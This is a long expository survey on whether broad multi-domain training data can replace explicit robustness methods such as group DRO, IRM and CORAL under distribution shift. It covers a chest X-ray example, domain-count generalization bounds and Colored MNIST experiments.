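# Can broad training data replace explicit robustness training under distribution shift?

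## The question and the terms it needs

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. It often lowers the model's accuracy. Developers have two general ways to limit this loss. They can train in the ordinary way on data from many sources, hoping that patterns that hold across all of them will also hold in a new one. Or they can change the training procedure to protect against shift directly. These special procedures add complexity, and several need extra labels, so it matters whether broad enough data makes them unnecessary.

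### A classifier moves to a new hospital

Suppose developers train a classifier to flag pneumonia, using chest X-rays from several hospitals. A hospital that contributed no X-rays then starts to use it.

The example is based on *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient-care network in Indiana. The three collections differed greatly. Patients averaged 63 years old at Mount Sinai, 47 at the NIH and 50 in Indiana, and most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays but in only 1.2 percent of the NIH's and 1.0 percent of Indiana's.

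Each of these sources is a *domain*, meaning a source of data with its own distribution. A domain can also be a single wildlife camera, an image style such as sketches, or one task environment for a software agent. The survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines a domain as a joint distribution of inputs and labels. Because the distribution is joint, two hospitals with identical scanners are still different domains if one of them treats far more pneumonia.

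The *domain population* is the set of domains where a model might be used, together with the probability of its use in each. For the classifier, that means all the hospitals that might adopt it, weighted by how likely each is to do so. Developers can't observe this population directly. They see only a few of its hospitals, which may not be a random sample, since the hospitals that share data may well be the ones with research departments.

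*Deployment shift* is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Training coverage* is how much of the variation in deployment is present in the training data. In medical imaging, the number of hospitals is a poor guide to coverage, because ten hospitals with the same make of scanner cover less of the variation between scanners than three hospitals with different makes.

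When films from Mount Sinai and the NIH are pooled, the hospital becomes a clue to the diagnosis, because a Mount Sinai film is nearly thirty times as likely to show pneumonia as an NIH film. A classifier can then lower its training error by identifying the hospital from text markers or the look of a particular scanner's images, regardless of how the lungs look. This link between hospital and diagnosis is a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A model that relies on one uses a *shortcut*. Pooling created this particular shortcut, which neither hospital's films contained on their own, so broader training data does not always make a model more robust.

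Shortcuts can also arise inside one hospital. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a study of COVID-19 X-ray classifiers, suggests that a machine used only in the COVID-19 ward may leave a recognisable pattern in its images, and that severely ill patients may lie down for an X-ray while others stand.

What extra data can do depends on which of two kinds of shift occurs. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) calls a shift *in-support* if any input from the new source could reasonably have come from the training source. Such a shift changes only how often familiar inputs occur. For example, if the training hospitals X-rayed most pneumonia patients lying down and the new hospital X-rays most of them standing, a classifier that uses posture as a shortcut will make more mistakes, even though the training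 data included both postures. An *out-of-support* shift brings inputs that the training source could not have produced, such as children's films for a classifier that saw only adults. Real shifts usually mix the two, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that purely in-support shifts are hard to find in nature.

### Ordinary training

The ordinary procedure is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It picks the model parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average error on all training data pooled together:

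$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a film, $y_i$ its label, $n$ the number of films, and $\ell$ a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. If $R_d(\theta)$ is the average loss on the $n_d$ films from hospital $d$, the same objective reads

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_d \frac{n_d}{n}\, R_d(\theta)$$

So each hospital counts in proportion to its number of films. If all the films Zech and colleagues collected went into one training set, the NIH would carry about 71 percent of the weight and Indiana about 2 percent. The objective favors any feature that lowers the average error, whether it is a shortcut or a sign of disease.

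There is a theoretical case for using ERM alone. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, observes that if the training domains are drawn at random from the domain population, and the developer knows nothing else about that population, then ERM is an optimal principle for minimising average error on new domains. Arjovsky doubts that either condition holds in practice, because test domains often come from a different population than the training domains, and developers usually know something about how domains differ that ERM does not use.

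### Training that targets shift

*Explicit robustness training* changes the objective or the handling of the data in order to protect against shift. Five families recur in the literature.

**Min-max training over groups.** Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replace the average with a maximum over groups that the developer defines in advance. The method is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

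$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; R_g(\theta)$$

A group can be a whole hospital, but more often it is a combination of a label and a suspect feature, so two hospitals and two diagnoses give four groups. The 1,353 NIH films with pneumonia make up less than one percent of the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai films. They have little effect on the objective under ERM, but under group DRO they determine it whenever the model does worst on them. The developer must know the group of each training film, but not of the films the model reads after deployment. Group DRO's protection extends to any new mixture of the groups in the training data, but not to a group missing from that data.

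**Invariance penalties.** A neural network turns a film into an internal set of features, its *representation*, and a final layer turns those features into a prediction. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for a representation on which one and the same final layer is the best choice in every training domain. If lying down predicts pneumonia strongly at one hospital and weakly at another, the best final layer would weigh posture differently in each, and the representation should drop it. The practical version of the method, IRM, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

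$$\min_\Phi \; \sum_{d} R_d(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \,|\, w=1}\, R_d(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

In this formula, $\Phi$ is the entire predictor and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient is large when rescaling the output would reduce the loss at some hospital, which is a sign that the predictor fits that hospital differently from the others. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

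**Alignment of representations.** These methods push the features from different domains towards the same distribution. CORAL, from Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, adds a penalty on the distance between the covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$ of the $d$ features in two domains:

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\| C_1 - C_2 \|_F^2$$

The subscript $F$ denotes the Frobenius norm, so the penalty adds up the squared differences between matching entries. The network has to be trained on the classification loss as well, because it could otherwise reduce the penalty to zero by mapping every film to a single point.

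*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which trains a second classifier to predict the domain from the features. The feature layers minimise $L_{\text{label}} - \lambda L_{\text{domain}}$, so they learn features that predict the diagnosis well but make the hospital hard to identify. Both methods began in domain adaptation, where the developer has unlabelled data from the target domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) instead applies them across the training domains, with no data from the target.

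Alignment and invariance can conflict. If pneumonia is thirty times as common at Mount Sinai, good pneumonia features should be distributed differently there, and alignment penalises them for it. Arjovsky and colleagues make the general objection that matching feature distributions sometimes enforces the wrong kind of invariance.

**Reweighting and de-biasing.** Reweighting gives some training examples more influence on the loss than others, usually so that the training data better resemble the data expected in use. De-biasing by curation edits the dataset until the spurious correlation is gone. Zech and colleagues built one such dataset, with 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH and the same 5 percent rate of pneumonia in both. These methods have features of both better data and special training. They belong with the explicit methods because the developer has to identify the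 correlation and act against it, whereas someone who merely adds hospitals does not. Reweighting is also more closely related to group DRO than it appears. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution of a min-max problem over training domains is a stationary point of some weighted average of the domain errors.

**Adversarial training.** Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, assume an attacker who may alter each input slightly:

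$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} \; \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The set $S$ contains the permitted alterations, for instance any that change no pixel's value by more than a small amount. In each training step, the procedure searches for the alteration that most increases the current model's loss, then trains on the altered image. The maximum is taken separately for each image, rather than over groups as in group DRO.

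### Measuring robustness

An *evaluation suite* is a collection of test sets meant to represent many kinds of shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses one with 213 test conditions. *Held-out domain rotation*, also called leave-one-domain-out evaluation, trains a model on all domains but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain. *Domain contamination* occurs when the training data includes material from a domain that is later used as an unseen test domain.

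A model's raw accuracy at a new hospital depends on both how good the model is in general and how well it withstands the move. To separate the two, researchers plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points fall close to a straight line once the axes are suitably rescaled. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern and also reports exceptions, including one involving tissue slides from different hospitals.

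Where the line exists, it says what shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model. *Effective robustness* is the surplus over that expectation. Taori and colleagues define it as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the prediction from the line. They also describe two imaginary models. Model A scores 80 percent on familiar data and 75 percent on shifted data, and model B scores 90 and 76. Suppose the line predicts 70 percent for a model like A and 80 percent for a model like B. Then A has an effective robustness of +5 points and B of −4 points, although B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data. A hospital choosing between the two should probably take B. Effective robustness is a tool for finding out whether a training method does anything special, and it does not rank models for use.

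Measuring effective robustness requires an in-distribution test set, but a model trained on broad data may not share one with a model trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses this problem.

### What it would mean to substitute

Broad data "substitutes for" explicit robustness training if a model trained on broad data with ERM does as well as one trained with the special procedure. There are at least three standards for judging "as well", and the answer can differ between them.

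The most lenient standard for replacement requires equal average accuracy on unseen domains, with each hospital weighted by its probability in the domain population. ERM targets this average when the training hospitals are a fair sample. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also use average accuracy to summarise DomainBed, their comparison of ERM with explicit methods.

A model's average error can hide large differences between domains. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives the example of a model with an average error of 0.25 that is perfect on three quarters of domains and wrong about every case on the rest. A model with an error of 0.25 on every domain has the same average, but the difference would matter to a hospital choosing between them.

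A stricter standard is therefore *equal worst-domain accuracy*, meaning accuracy on the domain where the model does worst. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) note in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that no method can guarantee good accuracy on every conceivable domain without some limit on how domains may differ. They propose requiring low error with a chosen probability instead, say at 95 percent of hospitals. Arjovsky points out that one hospital with very poor films can set the worst-case error for two models, so that they tie even though one of them is worse at an easier hospital. Arjovsky also separates worst-case performance as a goal from min-max training as a method, since a model can minimise its worst error over the training hospitals and still fail badly at a new one. So the choice between group DRO and ERM on broad data does not by itself determine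 whether a model meets the worst-domain standard.

The third standard is *equal accuracy against an adversary who chooses the inputs*. Arjovsky formally treats this as another worst case over domains, in which each permitted attack produces its own test distribution. These domains are unusual because the attacker studies the model and then builds a film to fool it, so the distribution depends on the model being tested. A developer could collect films from fifty more hospitals and still have none of this kind.

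## How many training domains the theory asks for

Learning theory usually counts examples, such as the number of labelled films a learner needs before its error on new films from the same hospital is close to its error on the films it trained on. That count is of little help for a classifier that will be used at other hospitals, because even ten million films can all come from one hospital. Dwork and colleagues instead count the domains, in this case hospitals, that a learner has to see. They call this number the *domain sample complexity* and show that a single property of the classifiers and the domains, taken together, very nearly determines it.

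### The setting

The training hospitals are independent random draws from the domain population $P$, and the hospital that later adopts the classifier is one more draw. The developer chooses a threshold $\tau$, the highest acceptable error rate at any one hospital, say 0.3. A classifier $h$ fails at a hospital $D$ if its error there exceeds the threshold. The quantity to control is the share of hospitals where it fails:

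$$\mathrm{Er}_{\tau}(h) = \Pr_{D \sim P}\left[\mathrm{err}_D(h) > \tau\right]$$

The learner should keep this share below a small number $\gamma$. An unlucky draw of training hospitals can mislead any learner, so the learner only has to succeed with probability $1-\delta$. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues set a similar goal, asking for low error at, say, 95 percent of hospitals.

Dwork and colleagues also assume that the class of available classifiers contains at least one whose error stays below $\tau - \alpha$ at every hospital, where $\alpha$ is a margin. The hospitals may otherwise differ in any way.

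### The domain shattering dimension

The *domain shattering dimension* measures how independently a classifier's error can vary from one hospital to another. A set of hospitals is *shattered* if, for every way of splitting it into two parts, some classifier in the class has an error below $\tau - \alpha$ at every hospital in the first part and above $\tau$ at every hospital in the second. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest shattered set.

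Take two hospitals, A and B, with $\tau = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and a class of four classifiers:

| Classifier | Error at A | Error at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All four patterns of success and failure occur, so the pair is shattered and $d = 2$. Good results at A are no evidence about B, and a learner therefore has to see both. Without classifier 3, every classifier that does well at B also does well at A, so the pair is no longer shattered and $d$ drops to 1.

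The dimension $d$ can be small even when the class of classifiers is complicated. It is zero if every classifier in the class has an acceptable error at every hospital. It also stays small when the hospitals are similar. Suppose the hospitals fall into $k$ groups, and within each group every classifier's error stays within $\alpha/2$ of its error at one representative hospital. Dwork and colleagues prove that $d$ is then at most $k$. For example, $d$ is at most four for a thousand hospitals that differ only in which of four scanners they own. This formalizes the point that coverage depends on the variety of hospitals rather than their number.

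### What more domains buy

From here on, $n$ is the number of training domains. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner that Dwork and colleagues study fails on a share of the population no larger than

$$O\left(\frac{d \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

The proof starts with a single bad classifier, one that fails at more than a share $\gamma$ of hospitals. The chance that $n$ random hospitals include none of its failures is below $(1-\gamma)^n$. For $\gamma = 0.1$ and $n = 50$ that is about half a percent, so the sample will very likely include a failure. But the class may contain a huge number of bad classifiers, and one of them may succeed at every sampled hospital by chance. The shattering dimension limits this risk. On a sample of $2n$ hospitals, the proof has to consider at most $(2n)^{O(d \log 2n)}$ distinct patterns of success and failure. Multiplying the number of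 patterns by the chance that a bad classifier shows no failures in the sample, then taking logarithms, gives the bound.

Doubling the number of hospitals lowers the bound by less than half because of the squared logarithm. Leaving aside the $\delta$ term, going from 10 hospitals to 20 lowers it by 15 percent, from 100 to 200 by 34 percent, and from 1,000 to 2,000 by 39 percent. The proportional reduction is smallest when there are few hospitals, which is a disadvantage for developers who have five or ten domains.

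A matching lower bound shows that the failing share cannot in general shrink faster than order $(d + \log(1/\delta))/n$, whatever the training method. The proof uses a population that puts most of the probability on one trivial hospital, which every classifier gets right, and spreads the rest over $d$ others. Each of these $d$ hospitals comes in one of two versions with largely opposed labels, and no classifier meets the threshold on both. The training data don't reveal which version an unseen hospital has, so a learner fails, in expectation, at about half of the unseen hospitals. An invariance penalty or a min-max objective cannot avoid this without some further assumption about how hospitals differ. The bound holds for a threshold slightly stricter than $\tau$, and it may require adding a few such constructed hospitals to the family.

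These bounds show how the number of training domains needed scales, but they are poor guides to the actual number. With $d = 5$ and a target of 10 percent failing hospitals, the developer would need about 3,300 hospitals if the constant hidden in the upper bound were 1. The lower bound, with the constant of 1/16 used in its proof, rules out only three hospitals or fewer. A developer is also unlikely to know $d$, which Dwork and colleagues describe as generally difficult to compute.

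There is a ceiling on $d$, set by the class's *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension* $v$, which is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For straight lines dividing a plane, $v$ is three, since a line can separate three suitably placed points in any pattern but never four. For every family of domains, $d$ is at most of order $v \log(1/\alpha)$, and some families reach that ceiling. So any class that can be learned from examples in one hospital can also be learned across hospitals, from a finite number of them. For large neural networks, $v$ is so large that the ceiling is of little practical use, and we have to hope that real hospitals are alike enough to keep $d$ far below it.

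### Why the guarantee does not carry over to pooled training

The upper bound holds for a min-max learner, which follows the group DRO objective with whole hospitals as groups. The learner needs enough films from each hospital to estimate every classifier's error there, and it needs to know which hospital each film came from. ERM on pooled data discards the hospital labels.

Dwork and colleagues use two classifiers to show that minimizing average error and minimizing worst-case error can lead to different choices. The first classifier has an error of 0.3 at every hospital. The second has no errors at half of the hospitals and an error of 0.5, no better than a coin toss, at the rest. If all hospitals contribute equally many films, ERM selects the second because its average error is 0.25 rather than 0.3. The min-max learner selects the first, whose highest error at any hospital is 0.3 rather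 than 0.5.

Adding training hospitals makes ERM more likely to choose the wrong classifier here. With five random hospitals, ERM picks the steady classifier only if at least four are hard, which has a 19 percent chance of happening. With a hundred, more than sixty must be hard, and the chance falls to about 2 percent. This is because more hospitals bring the measured average closer to 0.25, and at that value ERM chooses wrongly. The min-max learner errs only if none of the training hospitals are hard, which happens about 3 percent of the time with five hospitals and almost never with a hundred.

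ERM chose the classifier with the best average accuracy, and the example depends on a class in which no classifier does well at both kinds of hospital, so it doesn't show that pooled training generally fails. If a larger model could reach near-zero error at both, ERM would choose it too. A low enough average error also keeps the error low at most hospitals. By Markov's inequality, the share of hospitals with an error above $\tau$ is at most the average error divided by $\tau$. An average of 0.03 therefore leaves at most 10 percent of hospitals above 0.3, whereas an average of 0.25 allows up to 83 percent. ERM is a reasonable substitute for a min-max learner when its average error is far below what the developer can tolerate, but it is risky when the two are close.

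### Bounds for the average

How many domains ERM needs to reach a low average is the subject of Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*. They too assume that domains are independent draws from a population, and they allow any kind of difference between domains. Let $m$ be the number of films from each of the $n$ hospitals, let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and let $\hat L$ and $L$ be the average loss on the training data and on the population. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every classifier $f$ in the class satisfies

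$$L(f) \le \hat L(f) + 2\mathcal{R}_{mn} + 2\mathcal{R}_{n} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The $\mathcal{R}$ terms are *Rademacher complexities*, which measure how well the class can fit random plus and minus signs attached to the data, and hence how far it could overfit. For typical classes, ERM approaches the best classifier in the class at a rate of $1/\sqrt{mn} + 1/\sqrt{n}$.

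More films per hospital shrink only the terms that contain $m$. The last term depends only on the number of hospitals, $n$. At 90 percent confidence, it is 1.82 for five hospitals, which is higher than any possible loss. It falls to 0.41 for a hundred hospitals and 0.1 for roughly 1,660. Doubling $n$ cuts it by 29 percent. The min-max bound improves faster as $n$ grows because it assumes that some classifier meets the standard everywhere, which Li and colleagues do not assume.

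Based on their result, they argue that anyone who claims an explicit method beats ERM in theory should show that it converges faster or prove that its models can extrapolate to new domains without more data. They expect a proof of extrapolation to need specific assumptions about how the data are generated.

Li and colleagues also use the average to bound the loss on a single domain. With probability at least $1-\kappa$, the loss at a new hospital exceeds the population average by no more than $\sqrt{(1-\kappa)/\kappa}$ standard deviations of the loss across hospitals, which is 4.4 standard deviations at 95 percent confidence. They infer that a strategy that works for the average should also work for the worst case, because the same strength of regularisation minimises both bounds. The two-classifier example shows that this need not hold for the errors themselves.

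Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, object that such bounds treat domains as if they were ordinary data points. Domains are probability distributions, and distributions can lie near to or far from one another. The paper measures that distance by the cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other, the *Wasserstein distance*. The resulting bound again has complexity terms and a term for the number of films per domain. The term for the number of domains becomes, up to a constant,

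$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)\,(C-1)}{n\,K}}$$

Here $K$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the representation space, and $C$ measures how far any domain may differ from the average of all domains. If all domains are identical, $C$ is 1. If one hospital sees only children, and children make up a tenth of the overall patient population, $C$ is at least 10. Raising $C$ from 2 to 10 multiplies $C-1$ by nine, so the developer needs nine times as many hospitals to keep this term the same. This result is more informative than a bare $1/\sqrt{n}$, but it requires stronger assumptions. All domains must share one labelling rule, so that no two hospitals would label the same film differently, and the curvature must be positive.

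Wang and colleagues test the role of $n$ on three image collections with four domains each, one of which, PACS, contains photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They train a standard image network with ERM on one, two or three source domains and test it on a domain left out of training. A fourth condition adds three mixtures to the three real sources, using a method called MixStyle that blends the style statistics of two domains. In most cases the gap between test error and training error shrinks as the number of sources increases. The results fluctuate when photos are the target in PACS, and the number of sources matters less when clip art is the target in Office-Home, a collection of everyday-object images.

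This is weak support for the bound. Only three of the six sources are sampled from a real distribution, and blending styles is itself a form of explicit robustness training. The gap can also shrink because training error rises on more varied data, without any gain on the new domain. Wang and colleagues describe no step that holds the number of images fixed, so variety and quantity probably grow together. Four settings are also too few to distinguish a $1/\sqrt{n}$ curve from other falling curves. A companion experiment varies curvature by placing representations on spheres of different radius. Smaller spheres, which curve more, mostly gave smaller gaps, but training accuracy changed as well, so the paper presents the result as supporting evidence rather than proof of cause.

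### Invariance penalties and the number of environments

An invariance penalty also assumes that some relation between features and label stays the same in every domain. If that holds, a few training domains might be enough even for a new domain unlike any of them. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with a cause $X_1$ of the outcome $Y$, and a consequence $X_2$ of $Y$. In the hospital case, $X_2$ could be a breathing tube that doctors fit after the diagnosis. A regression on both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, where $\sigma^2$ is a noise level that varies by environment, their word for a domain. At training noise levels of 10 and 20, the weights are 0.91 and 0.95. ERM and min-max training both rely heavily on $X_2$, so they fail in a new environment where the noise is low. Min-max training works at noise levels between 10 and 20, while a predictor that uses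 $X_1$ alone works at all levels.

The general theorem, by Arjovsky and colleagues, requires many more than two environments. For linear models with $p$ input dimensions and a representation of rank $r$ (the number of independent directions it keeps), it requires more than $p - r + p/r$. With 100 inputs, that means more than 100 environments at rank 10 and more than 52 at rank 50. The environments must also differ in substance, a condition called *linear general position*. Splitting one hospital's films at random into fifty sets produces fifty samples from the same environment. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

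Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, find exactly how many training environments invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs in a similar linear model. Each input combines invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way in every environment, with $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to the label changes. Even with unlimited data from each of $E$ environments, the ideal invariant predictor is the best solution to the IRM objective if and only if $E > d_e$.

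This follows from counting equations. A combination of environmental features passes IRM's test if its best weight is the same in every training environment. Each environment imposes one equation on the combination, which has $d_e$ adjustable coefficients. As long as the equations do not outnumber the coefficients, some combination satisfies all of them. It looks invariant in training and lowers the training error, but nothing ensures that it will hold at a new site. If hospitals differ in twenty such features (scanner settings, text markers, posture and so on), the developer needs at least twenty-one hospitals. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that complex data will usually have far more environmental features than environments. With too few environments, some shortcut solutions that use no invariant features can have a lower training error than the ideal predictor.

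This requirement may also explain why two environments were enough in some cases. In Colored MNIST, a popular test, a network sorts handwritten digits into low and high while the ink colour acts as a shortcut. Colour is a single environmental feature, so two environments satisfy the requirement of having more environments than environmental features.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examines when the IRM penalty is worth using. Under *covariate shift*, where the inputs change but the relation between the full input and the label does not, ERM and IRM converge on the same ideal predictor and need about the same number of examples. When a hidden common cause links a feature to the label, or the feature is a consequence of the label, ERM stays biased even with infinite data from the training environments. In these cases, IRM gets within a distance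 of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the ideal predictor with on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ examples, provided it has enough environments. For relations that are polynomials of degree $q$ in $p$ inputs, the number of environments needed grows as $p^q$, so a cubic relation in ten inputs requires on the order of a thousand.

Their experiments on four versions of Colored MNIST agree with the theory. IRM and ERM perform alike on the covariate-shift version. IRM does better on the other three, where ERM does badly at every training size from 1,000 to 60,000 images. But the margin over ERM can make IRM look better than it is. On the version with a hidden common cause, IRM's error was 0.45 and ERM's was 0.7, while random guessing would give 0.5.

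### When ERM finds the invariant predictor anyway

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, ask why ERM is so often competitive. They prove that if the inputs include all direct causes of the outcome, and the causal relation is linear and unaffected by the environment or any hidden variable, then the ERM solution is already an invariant predictor, even with a single training domain. They concede that few real datasets meet these conditions.

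They argue more broadly that ERM improves when the training domains differ more from one another. On Colored MNIST, they hold the number of training domains at two and change only the second. In the first domain, colour disagrees with the label in 10 percent of images, and in the unseen test domain it disagrees in 90 percent. When the second training domain has 20 percent disagreement, ERM scores 28.3 percent on the test domain. When it has 50 percent, ERM scores 49.5 percent, about 21 points higher with the same number of domains. An ideal predictor that ignores colour would score 75 percent, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong.

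IRM, the explicit method, also scored higher with the dissimilar pair of domains than with the similar pair, though its results varied with its configuration. One configuration rose from 15.2 to 57.4 percent, and the other from 42.8 to 50.1 percent. IRM did not reliably beat ERM with the similar pair, and it led by at most eight points with the dissimilar pair.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of differences between domains. Colour carries no information about the label at 50 percent disagreement, so adding the second domain also weakens the shortcut in the pooled data. A regression experiment by Zheng and Teng has the same problem. ERM comes closer to the true model when they go from three domains to thirty, but the thirty domains have much more noise in the spurious feature on average, which would make ERM rely on that feature less even in a single domain. Developers can still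 conclude that the most valuable domain to add is one where the shortcut fails.

The paper's general theorems are less convincing. They assume that the divergence between any two domains is at most $\alpha$ (here a measure of shift) and conclude that a larger $\alpha$ gives better predictions. But domains that hardly differ also satisfy a large upper bound, so the theorems as stated would give them the same guarantee. Fano's lemma, which the paper lists among its tools, gives a lower bound on the error rather than an upper bound.

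### If the new hospital comes from another population

The guarantees for min-max training and for ERM all require that the deployment hospital is drawn from the same population as the training hospitals. Suppose that population consists mostly of research hospitals, but the classifier is deployed in rural clinics. If no type of hospital is more than $c$ times as common in deployment as in the sampled population, the share of failures can grow by a factor of up to $c$. When $c$ is 10, a guarantee of at most 5 percent failures becomes one of at most 50 percent. The average loss in the bound of Li and colleagues can grow by the same factor. If deployment includes a type of hospital that could not have been sampled, $c$ is infinite and neither bound gives any protection, however large $n$ was. The bound of Wang and colleagues also gives no protection for a domain with inputs that no sampled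 population contains, because $C$ is then infinite.

The linear results on invariance can hold in a new environment drawn from a different population, which is an advantage over bounds that rest on sampling alone. They do require the same mechanism to produce the label, and they no longer apply if the new clinic defines pneumonia differently or if an invariant feature stops being visible on its X-rays. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this advantage is fragile when the relation between features and inputs is non-linear. They construct a predictor that matches the ideal one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data and incurs almost no IRM penalty. In environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves like the ERM solution on nearly every input, and it is wrong almost every time if the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough. Training environments that cover the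 space of possible environments would prevent this, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM or min-max training could then be expected to do just as well.

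## What adding training domains does in images, medicine and robotics

Learning theory predicts that error on new domains falls as developers add training domains, but its bounds are too loose to give the rate. Experiments can measure the rate if they separate the effect of new domains from the effect of the extra data that nearly always comes with them. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on images from six hospitals instead of three, and it improves at a seventh. The number of images has probably doubled too, and twice as many images from the original three hospitals might have helped just as much.

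A *fixed-budget design* separates the effect of more domains from the effect of more data by holding the total number of training examples constant while varying the number of domains. With a budget of 12,000 films, three hospitals supply 4,000 each and six supply 2,000 each, so any gain from using six has to come from variety. However, each domain has fewer examples as the number of domains rises, so a drop in performance with many domains may only mean that there are too few examples from each.

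### A fixed budget spread over 3 to 17 domains

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, June 2026) reports a fixed-budget test on Rotated-Colored MNIST, which adds rotation to the Colored MNIST task. Each domain combines a rotation (in steps of 45 degrees) with a rate at which the ink colour disagrees with the label (in steps of 10 percentage points). As in Colored MNIST, a network that reads shapes perfectly scores about 75 percent. In the test domain, the digits are upright and the colour agrees with the label half the time, so colour doesn't help predict the label.

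The number of source domains ranges from 3 to 17, while the total number of training images stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues compare CORAL, at five strengths of its alignment penalty, with their own method, MESSI. MESSI divides the last part of the network into six sub-networks, or experts, and a router weights the experts for each image. MESSI aligns the features of two domains mainly where the same expert handles both. The table gives percent accuracy on the test domain.

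| Training domains | CORAL, weakest penalty | CORAL, strongest penalty | MESSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| 5 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 57.1 |
| 7 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 74.0 |
| 9 | 72.0 | 64.9 | 75.3 |
| 11 | 70.4 | 67.7 | 74.8 |
| 13 | 71.0 | 66.2 | 74.1 |
| 15 | 70.2 | 62.8 | 75.0 |
| 17 | 69.4 | 59.8 | 73.5 |

Variety matters here, since the weakest CORAL penalty gains 21 points between three and nine domains with no extra images. But almost all of the gain comes between five and nine domains, probably because of which domains were added. The domains are numbered by colour first. Excluding the test domain, colour agrees with the label in 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent of images in the first five. The pooled figure is 80 percent, so a network lowers its training error more by using colour than by using shape, which is right only 75 percent of the time. In the next two domains, colour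 agrees in 40 and 30 percent of images. Adding them lowers the pooled figure to 67 percent, which makes shape the better clue.

The results look as if the domains were added in this order, but Nguyen and colleagues say they drew the domains at random. Random draws would already have broken the colour shortcut in many of the three-domain sets. Yet with three domains, MESSI and four of the five CORAL settings all scored exactly 50.79 percent, which suggests that the networks were making identical predictions. Whatever the explanation, the number of domains poorly describes what changed between the rows of the table.

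Accuracy gradually falls after nine domains, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to alignment. CORAL pushes every pair of training domains towards the same features, and the number of pairs grows from 3 with three domains to 136 with seventeen. They prove that if the features must be exactly alike across all training domains, adding domains never increases the information they can carry about the label. For example, the model must discard a feature that works in twelve domains but fails in five. The theorem doesn't by itself imply lower accuracy on an unseen domain, but the experiment gives some support to the alignment explanation. Between its peak and seventeen domains, CORAL loses 2.6 points with the weakest penalty and 7.9 with the strongest.

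That doesn't explain the whole drop. Cutting the penalty weight from 10 to 1 shrinks the drop only from 2.9 points to 2.6, so some of it would probably remain with no penalty, perhaps because each domain supplies fewer images. The comparison has no row for ERM, which would have settled the matter, so the curve shows that alignment can get worse as domains are added, but not that ordinary training does.

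Results on real images weakly suggest the same. On PACS, with three source domains, Nguyen and colleagues list 83.8 percent for ERM and 81.4 percent for MMD, a method that aligns feature distributions much as CORAL does. On DomainNet, a larger collection with five source domains, ERM scores 41.6 percent and MMD 20.5 percent. However, DomainNet also has far more classes, so the number of domains is only one possible cause of the wider gap.

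### A third image source, and a thousand speakers

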